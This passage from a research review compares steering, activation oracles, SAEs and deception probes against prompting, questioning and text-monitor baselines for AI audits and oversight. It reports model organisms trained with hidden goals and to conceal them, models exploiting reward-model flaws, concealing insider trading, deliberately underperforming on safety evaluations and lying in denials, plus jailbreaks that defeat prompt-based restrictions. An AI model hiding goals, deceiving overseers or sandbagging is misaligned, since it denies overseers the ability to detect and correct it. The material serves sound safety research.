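Accurate labels improve the method. If a latent reliably makes Gemma write about baseball but its description mentions only statistics, it would get a concept score of 0 in AxBench, even though someone who knew what it did could use it.

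Setting the strength separately for each latent also helps, but the papers may not actually differ in this. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it "independently for every concept". The rebuttal did choose the strength more carefully, on 15 requests at a time instead of five.

Keeping only the 50 best matches changes the comparison, because the available latents then determine which concepts count. In AxBench the concept is fixed and each method has to produce it. The rebuttal's approach doesn't help a user who wants a concept outside the list. AxBench had also used labels to pick the latent that best detected each fixed concept, which raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The rebuttal's selection also seems to favour latents that steer well in general, since the selected latents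 still did better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen restored their old Neuronpedia descriptions.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts and layers. Simpler labels helped prompting, so they might have helped LoRA too.

Using labels also removes the SAE's main advantage, which is that it learns its dictionary without them. Anyone with tagged posts can calculate a difference-in-means vector for each tag without training an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test such vectors on their tags, so their comparison lacks the most obvious strong baseline. Labels are also cheap when a language model writes the examples. At AxBench's prices, data for 16,000 concepts would cost about $130. An SAE could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but neither paper tests that. The rebuttal's results also did not carry over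 to Llama-3.1-8B, where its steering worked poorly.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Prompting is the right baseline for testing whether steering is useful for controlling chat models. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that this comparison "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model to follow instructions, using far more data and computing power than any steering vector takes. But users of a chat model benefit from that training anyway, so they have no reason to give up the better method.

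GPT-4o mini wrote AxBench's prompts. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing prompts written by a large language model with one fixed sentence that told Gemma to include the concept even if it made no sense. In one of their tests, the fixed sentence did as well as the model-written prompts on the 9B model, where both raised the AxBench score by 1.06 points. On the 2B model, the fixed sentence raised it by 0.62 and the model-written prompts by 0.79.

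The objection is stronger when the claim is about the model's internals. A direction may still be related to baseball even if steering with it works less well than prompting. A random baseline is more informative here. Yang and colleagues made one by shuffling the labels before calculating the difference in means. On the 2B model, vectors from shuffled labels raised the average concept rating by 0.001, while vectors from the true labels raised it by 0.314. The true vectors therefore contain information about the concept, even though a prompt raised the rating by 0.957.

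### Steering that learns from prompts

Newer methods have closed much of the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attributed it to the training of earlier methods, which aimed to make responses containing the concept more likely. Their method, RePS, instead trains an edit that makes such a response more likely than the ordinary response to the same request. It also trains the reverse edit, which removes the concept.

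Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further and trained steering to imitate a prompt. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore learns how strongly to steer each token:

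x′ = x + α · max(0, x·u + b) · v

Here v is the steering direction, and u and b determine how strongly to steer each token based on its own activations. The best version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. The table compares layer-20 AxBench scores, some of which Heyman and Vandeputte took from earlier papers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
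| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer (2025) uses a second network to turn a description of the concept into a steering vector. It outperforms prompting by a very small margin, but A-PSR outperforms prompting by a substantial margin on the 2B model.

At the same level of coherence, A-PSR also made models express personality traits, such as sycophancy, more strongly than prompting did. The margin was about one point out of 100 on two of the three models tested and 12 points on the third. The training responses came from prompting the same models and keeping the successful attempts, so this kind of steering can improve on a prompt only if the prompt already works at least some of the time.

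### Counting the side effects

AxBench's score covers only three qualities of an answer, and steering can damage others. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured 11 side effects, such as lost knowledge, mistakes in maths, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. The table shows part of their results for the 2B model on 50 concepts. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the last two columns use AxBench's combined score.

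| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Score gained, English | Score gained, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 | 0.846 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 | 0.867 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.798 | 0.735 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 | 0.101 |
| SAE latent | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.039 |

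A-PSR again beat prompting on the combined score, but its answers lost more than four times as much relevance as the prompted ones. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompts also did more damage on average across the 11 side effects. To check whether this depended on counting all the side effects equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and the result held in more than 99.8% of them. When they drew weights that mostly favoured a few side effects, it held in 89% of cases on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

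This result doesn't make prompting the best choice for everyone. A user who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers might accept A-PSR's side effects, and can adjust the method's strength. But Yang and colleagues tested only one written prompt per concept, and a more insistent prompt might have produced as much of the concept as A-PSR did. Their models are also small and date from 2024. Prompting improved more than most steering methods when model size increased to 9 billion parameters, so its lead could be larger on today's models.

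### When a prompt is not enough

When steering and prompting are used together, the useful figure is how much steering improves on the prompt alone. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this on instructions about format and language, such as dividing an answer into three sections. On four models, prompts alone got 62% to 86% of the answers right. Adding a single-layer version of their method raised this to between 83% and 93%, a gain of 7 to 24 percentage points. Coherence fell on every model, by at most six points out of 100. Without the prompt, the same steering got only 55% to 66% right.

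Prompts can also fail when a user works against them. If a company tells its chatbot never to mention a certain subject, a user might write a jailbreak that gets the model to mention it anyway. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that such attacks defeated prompts, while RePS continued to suppress the concept. The user's text can't delete the company's edit to the activations, although it could still get around it. A prompt that works only on cooperative users is a weak baseline for this purpose, so a comparison should include attacks.

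Some behaviour is hard to change by prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests, for example, and a prompt telling it that it was not in one might have made it more suspicious. This is one reason investigators use steering in audits, where the obvious alternative is to question the model.

Steering can also provide causal evidence about a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage", and such damage makes it less useful in a product but still useful in research. A latent may seem to represent baseball only because of a quirk in the texts examined, like the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song titles. If amplifying the latent makes the model write about baseball, such a quirk is a much less likely explanation. A prompt can't provide this evidence, because it doesn't single out one latent. The experiment still doesn't show that the model uses the latent when it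 writes about baseball without steering. The steering strengths in AxBench could exceed the highest activity recorded on its test texts, so a steered model may be responding to activations it would never produce by itself.

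## Asking the model as a baseline for audits

In an alignment audit, investigators look for behaviour or goals that a model's developers did not intend. They can question the model or use white-box tools, which examine its internals. To test a white-box tool, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and measure how much the tool helps an auditor find the behaviour.

Suppose a model secretly favours one car maker, and an auditor discovers this with an SAE. If asking the model would also have revealed this, the SAE uncovered nothing hidden. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando* (2026), call this problem the *elicitation confounder*, in which a white-box tool gets credit for finding something that questioning alone could have revealed.

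### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let D be the questions an auditor has already asked, with the model's answers, and V any explanation the model gave. W is the tool's output, X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

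The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The gain can't be negative because the best predictor can ignore a useless tool.

A gain of five percentage points requires 0.05 ≤ √(I/2), so the tool must add at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information beyond what questioning reveals. That is less than 1% of the 0.69 nats that a yes-or-no answer can contain, so the bound rules out very little unless the added information is close to zero. If questioning already reveals everything relevant in the tool's output, the tool adds no information and cannot produce a gain.

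Real auditors can overlook patterns in a model's answers. A tool can improve their predictions by pointing to such a pattern, so a measured gain doesn't prove that the tool supplied information that wasn't already in the answers.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. Under one rule, the model answered yes when oversight was low, logging was off and a risk score was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give false explanations that cited only irrelevant fields, and a third got no training in explanation.

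An AI auditor saw ten inputs with the audited model's decisions and guessed the rule. Some auditors also saw one tool's output for the same ten inputs. A second AI model then applied each guess to 90 new inputs. To get an explanation from the audited model, Zhong and colleagues started its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because", a technique called prefilling.

The table shows the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points for most figures.

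| Auditor's extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, tree vote instead of an AI auditor | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

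RelP (relevance patching) and gradients estimate how much each field affected the decision. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a model into the words the model would output if it stopped there. Circuit tracing maps the internal steps that led to an output.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them helped the auditor most, with a gain of 8.8 points over having no extra information, compared with 6.4 for RelP. A researcher who tested only those models and didn't try asking them would have credited RelP with its gain and missed that asking worked better. When the models' explanations were false, they made the auditor slightly worse than no explanation did, and RelP was the best tool.

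The tree vote almost tied with RelP on the models with false explanations, at 78.5% against 78.7%. It is an ordinary program that samples many decision trees consistent with the ten known decisions and takes a majority vote among them. It uses no activations or explanations. It has the unrealistic advantage of assuming that the hidden rule is a decision tree. But its score shows that the ten decisions contained more information than the AI auditor extracted from them, so part of RelP's gain could come from making up for a weak auditor.

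RelP did better than the tree vote at identifying which fields the rule used. On the models with false explanations, its F1 score was 75.6%, against 70.7% for the tree vote and 64.2% for the auditor with no extra information. RelP also helped more when there was less evidence. With three known decisions instead of ten, it led that auditor by about ten points.

Most of the other white-box tools mainly reflected the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the importance each tool gave a field. After accounting for the field's identity and value, whether it was in the hidden rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, but 2% for the logit lens. The field's identity explained 47% of the variance in the logit lens's scores. An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to find a better method. Its best method was one to two points more accurate than RelP,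 mostly within the margin of error.

### A baseline that nobody had developed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more varied behaviours on a larger model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from invented documents describing the behaviour.

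Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, sometimes had one extra tool, and could submit ten guesses at the end. With chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits.

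Three of the extra tools were simple black-box methods: prefilling; text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format; and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. None helped, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a second version of each tool, in which an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results. Success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user sampling and 58.0% with text completion, the three highest rates of all the tools.

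The new versions had the same access to the audited model as the old ones, which the auditor had used badly. In two-thirds of the audits where it could use plain text completion, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. A researcher who tried only the old versions could have concluded that questioning finds about 35% of hidden behaviours and that finding more requires white-box tools. Like the keyword search before Jimmy Lin tuned it, the baseline was weak because nobody had worked on improving it.

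White-box tools had mixed results. They helped most on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But the improved text completion reached 86.6% on those models. On the models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. The worst tool, which steered the model towards honesty, had an overall success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time.

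One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. It did better still with the improved versions of prefilling and text completion, succeeding in 15 audits with each. With an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. For the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. With user sampling and the auxiliary model, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two of the models, because these models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

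Uneven effort doesn't obviously explain the white-box tools' lower scores, since Sheshadri and colleagues also developed the SAE and activation-oracle tools over several rounds and added filters to remove noisy output. They think more work could improve the results further. Text completion had a different advantage, because its raw text resembles the documents that half of the models were trained on. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

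### Semantic search in the auditing game

Auditors inside an AI company can also search the model's training data. This mattered in a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five too. It had apparently learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, and the researchers also trained it to keep this goal secret.

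Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Total hours of work | Found the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights, training data, no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts and responses only | More than 70 | No |

Team 1 seemed to show the value of SAEs. Its only active member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active. One latent responded to text about flaws in reward models, which led the member to the invented documents.

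Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a semantic search of the training data. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, although such documents made up only one in 10,000 texts. The search compared texts using a small, separate model and had no access to the audited model, so it can't have uncovered anything hidden in that model. The SAE, too, might have detected only that the sentence and the documents were about similar things. Either way, a method that needs much less compute could have replaced the SAE.

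The SAE did better when the query looked nothing like the documents. Searching with an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, usually failed, but the SAE could work on such examples. Two latents related to the flaws were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even after ordinary questions. But Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, and a real auditor might not have thought to look there.

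Team 4's failure is weaker evidence against questioning the model than it seems. Team 3 could have examined the model's internals but used only prompts and responses. With prefilling, it got the model to mention reward models and an "Oxford study", and searching the training data for those terms would have led directly to the documents. The team found them slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name. The main difference in access between teams 3 and 4 was therefore the training data, though the teams also differed in size and experience.

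Human teams can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that can repeat it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42% of the time. Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This suggests that the interpretability tools helped even agents that could search the data. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it tested them on, so the results may not carry over to other audits.

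### Descriptions of activations against the input text

Activation oracles and similar tools describe activations in words. The descriptions are easy to read, but it is hard to tell where their content comes from. A correct statement could come from the audited model's knowledge, the input text (which can often be recovered from the activations), or the describing model's prior knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier activation verbalization methods, Patchscopes and LIT (latent interpretation tuning). Patchscopes inserts the activations for one token into a second model while that model answers a question. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about the activations for a whole text. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. In the baseline, the second model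 got the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline with the text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, even though Patchscopes got one attempt per layer of the second model and was counted as correct if any attempt was right. These questions, which came from earlier papers on such methods, therefore can't show that a description reveals anything about the audited model.

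Li and colleagues also checked whether LIT's success could come from the text alone. They trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the imperfect reconstruction. This matched or beat LIT on four of the six question types and did worse on the two about athletes.

In a harder test, the audited model was taught invented facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food. The describing model had never seen these facts, so it could get them only from the activations. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The facts may have been hard for any method to read, since a linear probe in a related experiment was right only about a quarter of the time.

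Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement and trained only the describing model on invented facts. The audited model had no information about these people, so faithful descriptions of its activations should not have contained the facts. Yet the answers were right 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact. Some were probably lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but the rest must have come from the describing model. An auditor could mistake such an answer for evidence of hidden knowledge in the audited model.

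All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and they don't show that newer tools have the same faults. But anyone who claims that an activation oracle has revealed something about a model can make the same comparison by giving an ordinary language model the input text and the same question.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code that included a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers' AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

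They collected many such cases automatically. For each, an AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the chance that a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They ran the changed prompt to find the correct answer. The predictor could also question an activation oracle, look at SAE latents or use a natural-language autoencoder, another tool that describes activations in words.

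None of the three tools made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read only the conversation. This result held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help. The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes corrected its mistakes, but they led it to make new ones about as often.

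Similar tools have succeeded on planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. When researchers train a model to guard a secret word, the word can show up in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was already visible in the prompt. The predictor needed to know that the names caused the mistake, and the tools almost never provided this kind of link. The causal relationship was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

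Tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

Another test examined whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on the results of experiments on their own behaviour and, separately, on the other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. These models therefore showed no sign of using knowledge that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

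The experiment covers only behaviour whose cause can be found by editing a prompt, which auditors can do without white-box tools. These tools could be more useful where no such edit exists, for example in checking whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. The predictor also couldn't edit activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

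### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

The result of an audit can depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with one of three harmless quirks, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They had an AI investigator read samples of each model's ordinary responses. The investigator could often guess the quirk for one group of models, so they left that group out of their main results, which avoids one form of the elicitation confounder.

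An activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models where it had been planted in the usual way. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on these models' responses. The new models picked up the quirks and showed them about as often, but the oracle's success rate on them was only 16.3%. It was 10.8% on models that had acquired the quirk during a normal stage of their original training, in which the researchers had altered part of the data. Real flaws probably arise in a way closer to this, so the usual way of planting behaviours may make white-box tools look better than they are. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the data normally used to plant quirks has an unnatural style.

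Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted behaviours are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give a reason to doubt this. They examined 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to explain their decisions, and found that learning the rule had damaged them in other ways. The models gave worse answers in ordinary conversation, and an AI judge could often distinguish their reasoning from that of the original Gemma. One model gave no reason when prompted to explain its decision.

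Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a tool may fail on a planted behaviour because the model is damaged. Damage can also weaken the questioning baseline, since a model that has lost the ability to explain itself reveals little when questioned.

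Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They had an AI auditor question 163 of these models, with or without a white-box tool. Adding any of the three tools they tried helped the auditor find the racial bias, but adding steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. Questioning alone worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often when they reasoned step by step (a correlation of 0.79).

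Real models may also keep secrets better or worse than these ones. Marks and colleagues expect that prefilling could stop working as models get better at hiding information. They think that having a model write as the user might work for longer, because training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not affect what it writes in other roles. In their test, the model revealed the flaws in 1.2% of conversations where it also wrote the user's messages and in 11.4% of raw text completions. But its training documents stated the secret outright, and it mentioned the flaws in 2.4% of texts that it wrote with no prompt. A model that developed a goal without training on descriptions of it might have much less to reveal.

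## Text-only monitors and unaided judges as baselines for oversight

Audits look for hidden tendencies, usually before a model goes into use. Once it is in use, someone has to check its individual answers and actions. The obvious way is to read them, or have a second AI model read them, so that is the baseline a more elaborate method has to beat. If the supervisor can't tell whether an answer is right, AI advisers might help, and the baseline for them is the supervisor's unaided judgment.

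### Lies that any reader could catch

EleutherAI quotes a reply from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers by language models. In it, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will give a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then says the city is in Luxembourg. A linear probe might flag this reply, but anyone who read it would also notice the lie. A test full of such lies can't show that a probe would catch a lie that isn't obvious from the text.

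The fair comparison for a probe is a text monitor, a language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it is. A probe that only performs as well as the monitor may still take less compute to run, but that result doesn't support the claim that it detects something missing from the transcript.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and several later studies test these probes. One set of training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another came from simple role-play scenarios. The tests used more realistic scenarios, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies,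 they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught only 73.2% of the deceptive replies at the same rate of false alarms. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

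In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured how much the same probes improved a text monitor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged responses from five datasets, with and without probe scores. The scores generally helped, but Claude did better without them when the responses were programs that might contain a backdoor. On its own, the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.94. It was good at recognising deceptive responses but poor at identifying which statement in a response was deceptive.

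### A text-only judge that nearly matched white-box detectors

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. In the black-box track, a detector could read a conversation, question the suspect model and use a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The white-box track also allowed access to the suspect's internals. The table shows the AUROCs that EleutherAI, one of the teams, reported for the two validation datasets, averaged over three families of suspect models.

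| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers' judge was one of the baselines teams had to beat, and its score on Iris was already almost as high as possible. On Notus it did little better than guessing, but EleutherAI raised the score to 0.885 with the same kind of access. Its detector first had the judge answer the question without seeing the suspect's reply. The judge then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims and decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time.

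On Notus, EleutherAI's white-box detector scored only 0.02 higher than the improved text-only detector but 0.35 higher than the organisers' judge, so using the judge as the baseline would overstate how much internals added. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day also gained about 0.02 from internals, going from roughly 0.95 to 0.97.

Even this small gain didn't come mainly from reading activations. EleutherAI's detector showed the suspect model its own conversation, asked whether the reply had been honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used a linear probe only if the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims it could check.

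After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

### What a judge can know without reading the reply

A text-only judge can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the text. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, in which Gemma apologised and said it didn't know. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the others, so a judge couldn't use its wording to tell which replies were false.

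Three judge models could still tell Gemma's lies from its honest replies, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. EleutherAI reached a higher AUROC, about 0.82, with a simple baseline that ignored the reply and checked whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly. Among questions where the judge's own knowledge was the same, the judge could no longer reliably separate lies from honest replies.

The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This works because language models learn from much the same text, but it may fail when a judge supervises a far more knowledgeable model. A judge that sees only the question is therefore a useful baseline for a text monitor, just as a text monitor is for a probe.

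### A clearer win for probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. In the deceptive half, one of the model's statements contradicts an earlier part of the transcript. They trained both linear probes and more complex ones that combine activations from many tokens and layers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that carried out tasks with software tools. Some agents also had instructions to complete a harmful side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared each probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The main text monitor was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, which read the transcript up to each step and gave it a suspicion score from 0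 to 100.

When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B and each detector raised false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3 did. Every step counted as bad once the agent had begun the side task. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.987 and 0.980 for the strongest probes on two sets of tasks and 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors.

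These results are compatible because the AUROC is the share of bad steps caught, averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a lead of 28 points throughout them adds only 0.0028 to the AUROC. Low rates matter most in practice, because even at 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless steps a day would set off 100 false alarms a day.

The text monitor had access to neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect future models may not reason in readable text. Their result therefore doesn't show that probes beat the best monitors available today, which do read the reasoning.

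The agent's activations could also contain traces of the instruction to pursue the side task. These traces are unlikely to explain the probe's whole lead, since the harmless steps included those an agent took after receiving the instruction but before acting on it. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

Kimi K3 was also a general-purpose model, while the probes were trained on 153,000 labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same transcripts would be a stronger baseline. The team that overtook EleutherAI used a fine-tuned model, which suggests training can help detectors that work mostly from text.

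Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of the model a detector could access while holding the amount of training data and the size of the detector fixed. For lie detection in four language models, most of the benefit came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output. More access did not always help on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. But all their detectors were small networks with at most 30,000 parameters, which are much worse at interpreting text than a language model is, so the benefit of access to that layer could be smaller against a better text baseline.

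### When the text cannot reveal the lie

Two models can use the same words to deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other dishonestly. A reader who sees only the denials, and not the models' reasoning, can't do better than chance at identifying the dishonest one. In one such case, a probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

This beats any text monitor, but another simple baseline did as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight model organisms whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe. The models' output probabilities therefore contained about as much usable information as the probe extracted from the activations. On the agent tasks, however,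 the best probes beat this baseline at a 1% false alarm rate.

Seven of the eight model organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who had trained 13. One secretly believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' kind scored 0.50, and an older method based on output probabilities scored 0.52. A new probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.65, and a judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82.

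The judge leads partly because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose reasoning revealed their secret beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, so that monitor would get a perfect score on them. Neither study can therefore fairly compare probes with a monitor that reads the reasoning.

### Role-play and misleading cues

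von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answers came from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. Most of the eight existing probes they tested seemed to separate true answers from false ones fairly well.

Every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a rule based only on the system prompt would have scored perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, so that the rule would do no better than chance. The performance of some probes hardly changed, but others fell below chance.

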